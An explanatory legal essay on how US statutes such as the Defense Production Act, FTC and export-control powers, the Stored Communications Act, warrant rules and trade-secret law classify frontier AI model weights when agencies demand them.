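# How US law classifies frontier model weights when the government demands them

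## What model weights are and why their legal category matters

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. A working model consists of its weights, its architecture (the design that fixes how those numbers combine) and the code to run it. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable of their day) private. US agencies have several legal powers they might use to obtain or control such weights, but no general federal statute settles what weights are in law. Congress wrote each power to cover a certain kind of object, such as records, property, materials, services or technology. An agency can demand weights under a given power only if weights are the kind of object it covers. The legal category of weights is the kind of object a statute or court treats them as, and for most of these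 powers the right category is still open to argument.

### The file and its copies

The weights file for a model with one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, is about two terabytes if the developer stores each parameter in two bytes, a common format. The file fits on a portable drive small enough for a coat pocket, and a network connection running at ten gigabits per second can transfer it in a little under half an hour.

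The file contains little besides numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly ran examples through the model, measured how far off each output was, and adjusted the parameters slightly to reduce the error. No single number means much on its own, and an official cannot tell what the model can do by reading them. Someone has to load the weights and run them, which for a file this size takes at least a server full of specialised chips.

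In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) describes weights as the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy of a model. The main obstacle for someone who has a copy is getting the hardware to run it. A copied weights file works exactly as well as the original, and the developer can keep serving customers from the original. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the file private on its own servers, and others use the model by sending prompts and getting answers through a service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file.

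### An early official definition

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a model weight as a "numerical parameter within an AI model" that "helps determine" the model's output for a given input. Strictly, this defines only one of the trillion numbers. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, adopted the wording in a later report and noted that weights can belong to the pre-trained model, to intermediate checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) or to fine-tuned versions. A developer may therefore hold dozens of different files for what the public knows as one model, and a demand for "the weights" of that model does not specify which file.

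The definition is technical, and Biden adopted it only for the purposes of the order, so it would not have settled whether weights are records or goods under another statute. The order also directed the Commerce Department to collect reports covering the "ownership and possession" of certain models' weights. That phrase implies that someone can own weights but does not specify what kind of property they are. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and reported the revocation to Congress that March in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The definition is still useful as a description, but it has no legal force.

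### Five things a government may want

Officials who ask for a company's weights may want different things. The simplest is a copy. The agency gets its own two-terabyte file, the developer keeps the original, and the developer's customers notice no change. But the developer loses control over how the copy is used. It cannot switch the copy off, and the file does not include the filters and usage rules that the developer applies on its own servers. The copy also becomes outdated as the developer continues training.

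An inspection leaves the weights file where it is. Officials can't usefully read the numbers in the file as they could those in a ledger, so they inspect a model mostly by giving it prompts and studying its answers. The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order* describes a June 2026 executive order that provides for voluntary government testing of models within 30 days of their public release, with protection for confidentiality and intellectual property while officials have access.

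Sometimes the government wants to use a model on its own terms. The developer can run the model itself and deliver the answers without handing over the weights, so the dispute is likely to be over the terms. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers what the Pentagon might demand from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's contract prohibited uses such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". The government might demand Claude without the contractual restrictions, which would leave the weights unchanged. Or it might demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the safety restrictions from the model itself, in which case it would be demanding weights that did not yet exist.

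Custody, in which the government holds the weights and the developer no longer does, is the most drastic of the five. An army that takes over a factory shuts its owner out, but officials who take a copy of the weights may leave the developer with others. To deprive the developer of the weights, they would have to find every copy, including backups and files on rented cloud servers, or forbid the developer to use any that remained. The Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 statute that lets the president prioritise, allocate and gather information about goods and services for national defense, once included a power to requisition property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

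A ban on transfer stops a developer from passing on a model but doesn't give the government a copy. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before exporting or transferring two models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, according to the law-firm briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, on Mondaq, so it disabled both models for everyone. Although the department had obtained no copy of either model, the ban affected customers far more than quietly taking a copy would have.

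### How a demand power works

A demand power is a legal authority by which the government can require someone to hand over, show, supply, surrender or stop transferring something. It has four parts: who may make the demand, what it covers, what process it must follow, and what limits apply. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), codified under the heading *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, is a useful example because its text includes all four.

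The president may obtain "information", require reports and the keeping of records, take sworn testimony, and inspect a person's "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". The president can do this "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and can delegate the power to an agency. If someone refuses to obey a subpoena, a federal district court can order compliance and punish continued refusal as contempt. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

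The demand must be necessary or appropriate to administering or enforcing the DPA, though Congress left that judgement to the president. In 2003, Congress made clear that the president may demand information for studies of the industrial base. The president must also issue regulations ensuring that a competent authority has defined the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it starts, and that no federal agency already has adequate data. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the government may not publish the information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense.

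The government's powers under the Defense Production Act can also expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* gave 30 September 2026 as the expiry date for most of them. But Trump invoked part of the Act for oil production on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, so at least that part appears to have remained in force after September.

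Under section 705, the president may inspect weights if they are merely "property", but the section doesn't mention taking property away. Its language on production refers to documents and to "books, records, or other documentary evidence". An agency that wants a copy of the weights therefore has good reason to argue that they are records, while one content to run tests on the company's premises has less need to.

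The government's other powers use different processes. A subpoena is a written order to produce documents or give testimony, and an agency can often issue one without a judge's approval. A warrant is a judge's authorisation, based on probable cause, for officers to search a particular place and seize particular things. A licence is official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as sending a controlled item abroad. Compensation is the payment the Fifth Amendment requires when the government takes private property for public use.

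### Two demands for the same file

Suppose an agency acting for the president wants a company's two-terabyte file of model weights, and the agency's lawyers draft two letters. The first relies on section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA): "Produce all records containing the trained parameters of your current model." The second relies on Title I of the DPA, under which the president can require a company to accept contracts for materials and services: "Accept and perform, ahead of your other work, an order for the trained parameters of your current model, as materials needed for the national defense."

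The company can answer the first letter by arguing that a record documents something, as an invoice documents a sale, whereas weights are the working part of a machine. The agency will reply that the company stores the file, backs it up and logs its versions as it does with any other data, and that Congress added "other writings" to the list to make it broad. If the agency wins, it gets a copy. Under Section 705, a company that furnishes a sworn "true copy" need not produce the originals anywhere but where it usually keeps them. That rule was convenient for paper files, since the company kept its originals and the government got the contents, but a copy of the weights gives the government the model itself.

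The company will object to the second letter on the ground that it sells access to its model and has never sold the weights, so the file is not a product or item of supply. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Act says that "materials" includes raw materials, commodities, articles, components, products and items of supply, along with "technical information or services ancillary to the use of" such things. The agency can reply that Congress wrote "includes", which usually means that a list is not complete. It can also argue that if the hosted model is a product, the weights might be technical information ancillary to its use, although "ancillary" fits poorly because the model cannot exist without its weights.

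The two letters would also have different results if they succeeded. The first would give the agency information for administering the Act, a purpose that seems unlikely to cover running the model on everyday military work. Section 705 mentions no payments except witnesses' fees and mileage. The second letter would create a contract with a price and terms of use, and the government could use the model within those terms.

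Whom a demand affects also depends on how it defines the controlled object. Rozenshtein argued that if the June 2026 letter to Anthropic controlled the weights, it would hardly have affected ordinary users, who never receive them, but would have applied to Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. If it controlled any access to the running model, it covered every foreign customer. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, makes much the same distinction, arguing that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology under the export rules, while calling an exchange of prompts and answers a release is "a considerable stretch".

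### One file in several categories

Weights can belong to more than one legal category at once, because each category depends on a different fact about the file. The two-terabyte file is a record if "record" covers data that a company stores in the course of business. It is a trade secret if its secrecy makes it valuable and the company takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. It is controlled technology if the export rules cover it. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025, now defunct, briefly covered certain weights and gave them their own control-list number, ECCN 4E091. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) contains the rule's text.

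If model weights were a record, a trade secret and a controlled export all at once, each category would have a different legal effect. An agency could subpoena the file as a record, and the company could request confidential treatment because the file is secret. If the agency then gave the file to a contractor for testing, the contractor might need an export licence before letting a foreign employee handle it, even in an office in Virginia.

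The legal categories that apply to model weights can change even when the weights themselves do not. If the developer posts the file for anyone to download, the weights are no longer a trade secret, and the developer could try to invoke the exception in the export rules for widely disseminated software. The file on the developer's own servers would still be a record, though an agency would hardly need a subpoena to get it.

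## Weights as stored records

Agencies demand records from companies every day, usually without a judge's prior approval, and they seldom pay for what they receive. If weights are records, officials can use the same powers to demand them from a frontier developer. Four of these powers matter most. A grand jury, the panel of citizens that investigates federal crimes with a prosecutor, can issue subpoenas. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices and competition, can issue civil investigative demands. The president can use section 705 of the DPA, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs controls on dual-use exports, has its own investigative powers. The wording of what a company must produce or show differs for each power.

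| Power | Words for the object | What officials can get |
|---|---|---|
| Grand jury subpoena (Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 17) | "any books, papers, documents, data, or other objects" | A copy, or the drive that holds the file |
| FTC civil investigative demand (15 U.S.C. 57b-1) | "documentary material", "tangible things", "information" | A copy, a drive, a written report or testimony |
| DPA section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555) | "information"; "books, records, and other writings, premises or property" | A report, an inspection and probably a copy |
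| BIS investigation (50 U.S.C. 4820) | "books, records, and any other information" | A copy or an inspection, and seizure if the weights are a controlled item |

### How well a weights file fits each power

The grand jury rule fits weights most easily. The committee that drafts the federal criminal rules added "data" to Rule 17 in 2002, explaining that information might exist in formats that the older list of books and documents did not cover. A weights file is data on any reading, and the company must "produce" it, so the prosecutor gets a copy. But prosecutors may use a grand jury only to investigate possible crimes. They could subpoena weights to find out whether an employee had sold them abroad, but not to equip the army with a model.

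For the FTC, the U.S. Code defines documentary material to include any "tabulation, chart, or other document". A tabulation is an arrangement of figures in rows and columns, which comes close to describing how developers store parameters. The commission's rules also extend its demands to electronically stored information. If a court still found that weights were not documentary material, the FTC could treat a drive holding them as a tangible thing and ask for the drive. A company must "submit" tangible things, but it keeps the originals of documentary material and makes them available for "inspection and copying or reproduction". The FTC can also require sworn answers about the weights without demanding the file.

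An FTC demand must state the conduct under investigation and the law the company may have broken, and it must describe each class of material clearly enough to be identified. The company has up to 20 days to petition the commission to change or withdraw the demand, and a petition pauses the deadline for complying with the disputed parts. If the company still refuses, the commission must go to a district court. A company that complies must certify under oath that it has produced everything in its "possession, custody, or control", which would include weights on rented servers.

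Section 705 covers inspection of weights because they are at least property. To get a copy, an official has to classify them as "information" or as documents that a court can order the company to produce. "Information" is probably the government's better option, because a trillion stored numbers are information in the ordinary sense. A developer could argue that Congress listed the word alongside reports and sworn testimony, and so meant facts about an industry rather than its products.

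The section also lets a company keep its originals where they are by entering into a stipulation, an agreed statement of what the records contain. A written statement can fully replace an invoice, but it could not convey the contents of a weights file. A developer could still offer to stipulate the facts the agency hoped to learn from the file, such as the model's size or the date training ended.

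Section 705 may soon remain in force after most of the DPA expires. A spending bill moved the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 1 September 2026), and Trump signed it on 2 September (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a separate bill that would extend the Act to 2031, but the Congressional Research Service had found no Senate companion as of August.

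If Congress lets the Act lapse, the two sides would disagree about whether section 705 still applies. Under the U.S. Code, the power lasts while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the expiry clause ends most of the Act, and section 705 is not among the exceptions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The government has the better argument, since the two-year extension would otherwise have no effect. For some purposes, it could also rely on the U.S. Code's *Data collection authority of President*, which repeats the wording of section 705 almost exactly for several chapters of defense-acquisition law.

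BIS has the broadest wording of the four. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section for export controls lets it "require, inspect, and obtain" books, records "and any other information" from anyone subject to the statute. Weights fit that wording even if they are not records. The subpoena clause is narrower, covering books, records and other writings, but the provision that lets courts enforce those subpoenas adds "regardless of format". An older export statute, in the U.S. Code (2017), let officials inspect premises and property under the same information power. Congress left those words out of the current information clause and gave BIS a separate power to inspect, search, detain or seize "items, in any form, that are subject to controls".

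That last power extends beyond records. If weights are a controlled item, officials might seize them, and the same section allows the government to seek forfeiture of seized property, "tangible or intangible". BIS might therefore be able to take custody of weights as well as demand information, which the other three powers don't allow. But BIS may use its powers only to enforce the export-control statute. If a company refuses a subpoena, a district court must notify it and hold a hearing before ordering it to comply.

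### Reports about weights under section 705

The government has used section 705 to require AI developers to report facts about their weights, but not to hand over the weights themselves. Section 4.2 of Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require "information, reports, or records" from companies developing dual-use foundation models. These were broadly capable models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The companies had to report who owned and possessed the weights and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. They also had to report their training plans and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

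BIS first collected the information through a mandatory survey issued on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system (Federal Register, 2024) under which companies would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that no longer met the reporting conditions would have to file seven more quarterly reports affirming that nothing had changed.

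BIS justified using a defense production statute to ask about AI safety by arguing that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software were coming to depend on AI models. It said officials therefore had to know how many companies could build such models, how reliable the models were, and whether an adversary could steal or disable them. The questions about weights followed from the last concern. Officials can judge how well a company guards its weights by reading about its access controls, and would learn little about those controls from the weights themselves. Collecting copies would also have given thieves another target.

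Neither the order nor the proposal now imposes a legal duty. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) listed the proposal as unfinished in November 2024. Trump revoked the order two months later, and BIS appears never to have issued a final rule. But revoking the order did not change section 705, so a president could send a similar survey without new legislation.

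How much the episode helps the government is debatable. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) argues that Biden's use of the Act makes it harder for a company to claim that the statute does not reach AI at all. He adds that this does not make every demand lawful, and that the reporting duties were far more modest than an order to supply a model under Title I. Within section 705, the survey is a precedent for asking where the weights are and who can open the file, but a weak one for asking for a copy, since BIS never asked for one and no court had to decide whether it could.

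### Weights on a cloud host's servers

Many developers train and store models on a cloud provider's computers. An agency might therefore demand the weights from the provider, which may have less reason than the developer to contest the demand. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 statute on data that service providers hold for their customers, restricts such demands. Congress wrote it with email and early data-processing companies in mind, so applying it to weights takes several steps of reasoning.

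The Stored Communications Act applies only if the host is a provider that the statute covers. Section 2711 of Title 18 defines a remote computing service as "the provision to the public of computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. A cloud company that rents servers to anyone who pays clearly fits this definition. A data centre that a contractor built and runs for a single developer may not, because it serves no wider public. A developer that keeps weights on its own machines is not providing a service to the public, so an agency that wants those weights has to approach the developer, and the Act gives the developer no extra protection.

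The checkpoint must also count as the "contents" of an electronic communication. The statute defines an electronic communication as any transfer of "data, or intelligence of any nature" by wire or similar means. A developer that uploads a checkpoint has transferred data, even though nobody sent the file as a message. If the developer trained the model on the host's machines, it uploaded code and training examples, and the host's computers produced the weights from them. Section 2703 covers those weights too, because it includes material "created by means of computer processing of communications" that the customer sent. Cloud companies and prosecutors ordinarily treat a customer's stored files as contents, although no court appears to have decided the point for model weights.

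The developer would be worse off if it lost this argument and weights were instead treated as a "record or other information pertaining to" a customer. Prosecutors could then get them with a court order based on specific facts showing relevance to a criminal investigation. They would not need probable cause, and section 2703 would not require them to tell the developer.

Finally, the host must hold the file on the customer's behalf, and solely to provide storage or processing. A private backup meets this test, but it is less clear whether a copy does when the host also sells access to the model, as Amazon does with Anthropic's Claude through its Bedrock service. Such a host may keep a copy under a commercial licence and use it to serve its own customers. An agency could argue that this copy is part of the host's business and that an ordinary subpoena can reach it. The outcome would probably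 depend on the contract between the two companies, including whether the host's staff may open the file.

If the checkpoint passes these tests, section 2703 lets the government use a warrant to require the host to disclose the contents without notifying the customer. The government can instead use a subpoena, or a court order based on specific facts, but it must then notify the customer beforehand. It may delay that notice for 90 days at a time if early warning would endanger someone or seriously harm the investigation.

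In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, requires a warrant for the contents of a customer's email. Prosecutors have since generally obtained warrants for stored contents of all kinds. A warrant requires probable cause to believe that the file is connected with a crime, so the FTC cannot get one for a civil investigation, and neither can a defense agency that simply wants a model. Such an agency would do better to send its demand to the developer.

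The statute never requires the host to tell the developer about a demand. Any notice it does require must come from the government. The host may warn the developer unless a judge forbids it under section 2705, and large cloud companies commonly promise in their contracts to give such warnings when the law allows. If the host receives both a warrant and a gag order, the developer may not learn for months that the government has its weights.

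Section 2702 bars public providers from disclosing customers' contents except in listed situations, so a host may not simply volunteer the file. One exception is an emergency in which the provider believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury. Officials could press a host to use this exception if they thought a model was about to help cause a disaster. But it covers only communications relating to the emergency, and it permits disclosure without requiring it.

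Justice Department guidance also steers prosecutors towards the developer. *Seeking Enterprise Customer Data Held by Cloud Service Providers* (2017), from the department's computer crime section, advises them to ask a business for its own data where this is practical and will not compromise the investigation. Meanwhile, they can require the host to preserve a copy for 90 days, renewable once for another 90, so that the developer cannot delete the evidence. The advice makes less sense if the business is a criminal enterprise or prosecutors trust nobody there. The guidance does not bind courts, and a developer could not have a warrant thrown out because a prosecutor ignored it.

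### Warrants under Rule 41

Prosecutors can also get a warrant to search the developer's own premises. Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 41 defines property to include "documents, books, papers, any other tangible objects, and information". The word "information" settles most arguments about whether a weights file counts as property. The rule also lets a judge authorise officers to seize storage media or copy electronically stored information, and to examine it later.

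The harder requirement is the link to a crime. Officers may take evidence of a crime, contraband, the proceeds of a crime, or property used or meant for use in one. A stolen copy of the weights on a thief's laptop plainly qualifies. A developer's original might qualify as evidence if investigators needed it to prove that the laptop held the same model. The developer doesn't have to be a suspect, because the Supreme Court held in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978) that officers may search the premises of an innocent third party. Under Justice Department rules, however, federal officers should prefer a subpoena for documents held by a disinterested third party, unless using one would put the evidence at risk.

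Officers with a Rule 41 warrant can copy the weights or remove the drives that hold them, which is closer to taking custody. The developer can ask the court under Rule 41(g) to return its property, but Rule 41 expressly allows officers to keep a copy of electronic information they have seized or copied.

### Relevance, burden and reasonableness

Judges give agencies wide latitude over subpoenas. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers resisted subpoenas from the Labor Department's wage and hour administrator. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not require probable cause for the subpoenas. It required instead that Congress had authorised the investigation, that the documents were relevant to it, and that the demand was "adequate, but not excessive". In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Court allowed the FTC to demand reports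 from salt producers on whether they were obeying an earlier order. It reasoned that an agency may investigate merely because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. Grand juries have more latitude still. Under *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), a company challenging a subpoena as irrelevant must show no reasonable possibility that the material will help the investigation.

Under these tests, a developer would struggle to defeat a demand for information about its weights. It would have a stronger case against a demand for the weights themselves, because the agency has to explain what it would learn from a trillion numbers that it could not learn more simply. Suppose BIS suspects that a company has sent its model to a foreign buyer. BIS could check transfer logs to see whether a two-terabyte file had left the network. If it found a file abroad, it could compare that file's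 hash, a short code computed from the file, with a hash of the weights supplied by the developer. The hashes would match only if the files were identical, so BIS could make the comparison without obtaining the weights from the developer.

The agency has a stronger case if the buyer has altered the model. Further training changes the weights, so the hashes no longer match. An investigator would then want to compare the two sets of weights directly, since a fine-tuned model usually stays numerically close to its parent. The developer's weights are relevant to that comparison, though the developer could offer to run it on its own premises under supervision. Courts do not require an agency to choose the least intrusive method, but a judge who thought a copy excessive could narrow the demand.

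A developer would find it hard to object that copying the weights is a burden. Courts usually ask whether compliance would seriously disrupt a company's business, and copying the weights takes less than an hour. The more serious concern is that someone could steal the government's copy. A judge would probably impose security conditions to reduce that risk, and might refuse the demand altogether if the agency had nowhere safe to keep the copy.

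Inspections follow a stricter rule than subpoenas. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that safety inspectors generally needed a warrant to enter the private parts of a business without consent, though a judge can issue this kind of warrant on less than the usual evidence of wrongdoing. A few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing, are exceptions, but frontier AI has no comparable history of regulation. The inspection clause of section 705 therefore probably does not let officials enter a developer's offices and demand to run the model without consent, a warrant, or an order that the company could contest before complying.

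A corporation cannot withhold model weights on the ground that they might incriminate it. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination does not protect corporations, and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that an employee who keeps a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate that employee personally. The BIS statute expressly provides that the privilege is no excuse for refusing, and it offers immunity only to an individual who claims the privilege. The Fourth Amendment does protect corporations, however, and the Court in *Hale* found the subpoena so sweeping that it was unreasonable under that amendment.

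### Whether copying is a seizure

The Supreme Court defines a seizure of property as a "meaningful interference" with someone's possession of it. By that definition, an officer who copies a weights file seizes nothing, since the developer still has the file and can use it as before. *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987) supports this view, holding that a police officer did not seize anything by writing down serial numbers. In *United States v. Gorshkov* (2001), a federal trial court extended the reasoning to computer data, partly because the copying had not prevented anyone from using the originals.

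The legal scholar Orin Kerr, by contrast, argued in *Fourth Amendment Seizures of Computer Data* (2010) that electronic copying should usually count as a seizure, because it preserves information for the government to search later. Some courts have likewise treated copied data as seized, particularly when investigators kept whole drives that included material outside their warrant. Rule 41 doesn't settle the matter, because its phrase "the seizure or copying" of electronic information could mean that the two are different or merely that officers may do either.

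The *Hicks* reasoning is harder to apply to weights than to serial numbers, because someone who copies a weights file acquires the model, whereas writing down a stereo's serial number doesn't give anyone the stereo. The developer keeps possession but loses the power to exclude others, which is most of a closed-weight model's value. A court would call the copying a seizure if it recognised this loss as interference, but not if it considered only whether the developer could still use its file.

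Whether copying weights counts as a seizure matters most when officials copy them without legal process, for example if a contractor with server access passes them a file. If the copying is a seizure, officials need a warrant or an exception to the warrant requirement. If it isn't, the developer must argue that opening or running the file was a search. The classification matters less under a subpoena, which must meet the reasonableness test from *Oklahoma Press* either way.

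### Whether a working model is a record of anything

A developer could still argue that weights are not records because they are the working part of a machine. If "record" covered any computer file, the argument goes, an agency could subpoena every digital product a company makes, from video games to aircraft control software.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Yates v. United States* (2015) lends this some support. The justices had to decide whether a ban on destroying any "record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct an investigation covered fish. Four of them read "tangible object" in light of the words around it and limited it to things used to record or preserve information. A fifth agreed with the result. A developer could similarly ask a court to limit "other writings" in section 705 to things that resemble books or records.

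A hard drive full of parameters fits the test in *Yates* much better than the fish in that case did, because a drive exists to preserve information and the parameters are information that a training run produced. Developers save checkpoints partly as records, so that they can return to an earlier state or work out when a fault appeared. A weights file can also preserve some of the model's training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this counted as reproducing them. In the same month an English judge held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the training images. Both were foreign copyright cases about different models, so they give American courts no rule about records, but they suggest that whether a weights file records something may depend on the particular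 model and on what an investigator is looking for.

Source code is a closer comparison, since it also performs tasks and companies also guard it. Litigants in American patent and trade-secret cases still routinely accept that the other side can demand it in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Courts have limited the danger by controlling access. Typically, the other side's experts read the code on a computer with no network connection, under limits on what they may print or take away. An agency investigating a model could similarly test it on an isolated machine at the developer's premises.

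The argument that weights are not records is therefore unlikely to defeat a demand by itself. It does not help against a grand jury subpoena for "data" or a BIS demand for "any other information". Under section 705, it might exclude weights from "records", but the government could still demand them as "information". The developer's better objection is still that an information power has a limited purpose. An agency that planned to use the copy for its own operations would struggle to name an inquiry that the copy served.

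## Weights as trade secrets

Model weights are very probably trade secrets, and a developer is likely to say so when the government demands them. But trade-secret law mainly protects owners from competitors and thieves. It gives a developer little ground for refusing an agency that has valid authority to demand the weights, though it affects how officials may inspect them and to whom they may show them.

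### How weights fit the federal definition

The definition of a trade secret in 18 U.S.C. § 1839 begins with "all forms and types" of business, scientific or technical information. Its examples include formulas, compilations, programs and codes, and it covers information however the owner stores it. A model's weights are technical information on any view, so it hardly matters here whether a working model is a record of anything.

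The information must also have "independent economic value" because other people do not know it and cannot readily find it by proper means. Until 2016 the statute applied this test to the public's knowledge. It now applies the test to the knowledge of people who could profit from the information. For weights, those people are rival developers and companies that could host the model. Closed weights have this kind of value, since anyone with the file and enough chips could sell the same service without paying for the training.

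Competitors can still learn much about a closed model by using it. In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's answers. Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, cites Anthropic as saying that roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. The statute treats reverse engineering as a proper way to learn a secret, but lawyers disagree about whether collecting answers on this scale qualifies, especially when the terms of service forbid it. A distilled model has its own weights, however, and does not reveal the original's. Tishler treats the status of a model's answers as the hard question and concludes that frontier weights "comfortably satisfy" the definition of a trade secret.

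Finally, the owner must take "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* describes a federal appeals court ruling that a software company adequately alleged such measures by citing its employees' confidentiality and invention agreements. The court said that what is reasonable depends on the nature of the secret and its context. For a frontier model, a judge would probably also expect protections such as encryption and strict limits on who can open the file. Storing the weights with a cloud host should not defeat the claim if the contract requires the host to keep them confidential.

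No American court appears to have decided in 2025 or 2026 whether a model's weights are a trade secret. A court may soon have to, because litigants are increasingly asking whether AI models and algorithms qualify, according to Baake's *Protecting AI As a Trade Secret Can Create a ‘Goldilocks’ Problem* (2026). Two cases brought by Elon Musk's company xAI came close to this question. In one, xAI accused OpenAI of encouraging former xAI employees to steal source code and other confidential information. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the suit for the second time on 15 June because asking new employees about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. She did not have to decide what counts as a secret to reach that conclusion.

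In the other case, xAI challenged a California law that makes developers publish general information about their training data. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser 2026) explains that a federal court refused in March to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any trade secret. xAI appealed. A challenge to a demand for the weights themselves would not have that weakness.

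### Why developers rely on secrecy

Developers depend on trade-secret law partly because copyright may not cover weights. Copyright requires a human author, and Musser argues that weights lack one because they come from a mathematical training process. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed the requirement in a case about a computer-generated picture.

Engineers choose the architecture and training data and decide when to stop training, and a developer could compare these choices to a photographer's choice of scene and lens. But no one can tell from those choices what value a particular parameter will have. The cost of training does not support a copyright claim either, since the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that effort alone does not make a work copyrightable. The doubt about copyright in weights does not extend to code that people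 wrote to train or run the model.

Patents are a poor substitute for trade-secret protection because an applicant must define a specific invention that is more than an abstract idea and describe it publicly. Musser argues that AI progress comes mostly from better data, heavy spending on computing and accumulated know-how, which are hard to define in a patent application. Trade-secret law can protect all of these, and the weights that result from them, but only while they remain secret.

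### Why secrecy rarely defeats a demand

Trade secrets have only a qualified privilege in federal litigation, so a judge weighs the harm of disclosure against the need for the information. In *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979), where a law student had asked for the Federal Reserve's current instructions for trading government securities, the Supreme Court quoted a treatise: "there is no absolute privilege for trade secrets and similar confidential information". The Court added that judges seldom forbid disclosure altogether and more often limit it to the lawyers or parties in the case.

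Companies have also failed to stop agency subpoenas by claiming trade secrecy. In the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corporation* (1980), three insulation makers under antitrust investigation withheld documents they said contained trade secrets. The appeals court enforced the FTC's subpoenas. It also removed conditions the trial judge had added, including immediate notice to a company if Congress asked for its documents. In the court's view, an agency chooses its own safeguards, and a judge may add to them only if the agency has abused its discretion.

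That ruling makes it harder for a developer to obtain security conditions from a judge enforcing a subpoena. The developer would have to show that the agency's precautions were unreasonable. The D.C. Circuit presumed that the FTC would act in good faith "until evidence appears to the contrary", and a recent break-in at an agency's network might be such evidence. A judge could also find that an agency had abused its discretion by planning to keep a frontier model on an ordinary office server. The insulation makers also asked the court to order the FTC to return their documents when the investigation ended, but the court said it was too early to decide.

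The Defend Trade Secrets Act also gives developers little protection against a government demand. The 2016 statute let owners sue over stolen secrets in federal court, adding to an older criminal law. Under sections 1831 and 1832 of Title 18, a thief can go to prison for up to 10 years, or 15 if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government. But section 1833 exempts "any otherwise lawful activity conducted by a governmental entity". The activity must already be lawful, so an agency demanding weights still needs authority from another statute. An official who secretly sold the weights to a competitor would not be exempt and could face prosecution.

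Section 1833 also protects individuals who disclose a trade secret to an official in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who believed a developer was breaking the law could therefore describe the model to investigators without trade-secret liability. It is less clear that the protection would cover an employee who gave them the whole weights file when a description would have been enough.

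### Controlled inspection

In lawsuits between private parties, judges protect trade secrets mainly through protective orders, which set out who may see confidential material and how. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), from authors' copyright suits against OpenAI, lets the authors' lawyers and up to three outside experts read source code on a computer with no network connection, normally at the offices of OpenAI or its lawyers. They must give five business days' notice and leave their phones outside. They may take notes but may not copy any lines of code into them, and OpenAI may watch from outside the room to check for copying.

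The order does not mention weights, and some of its terms would make little sense for them. For example, it lets the authors' side print no more than 50 consecutive pages of code. At 500 numbers to a page, 50 pages would hold 25,000 parameters of a trillion-parameter model, and nobody could learn much from them. Experts would need to run the model, which takes a far more powerful computer than reading code does. An order for weights would have to specify which tests experts could run, whether they could retrain the model, and who could keep its answers.

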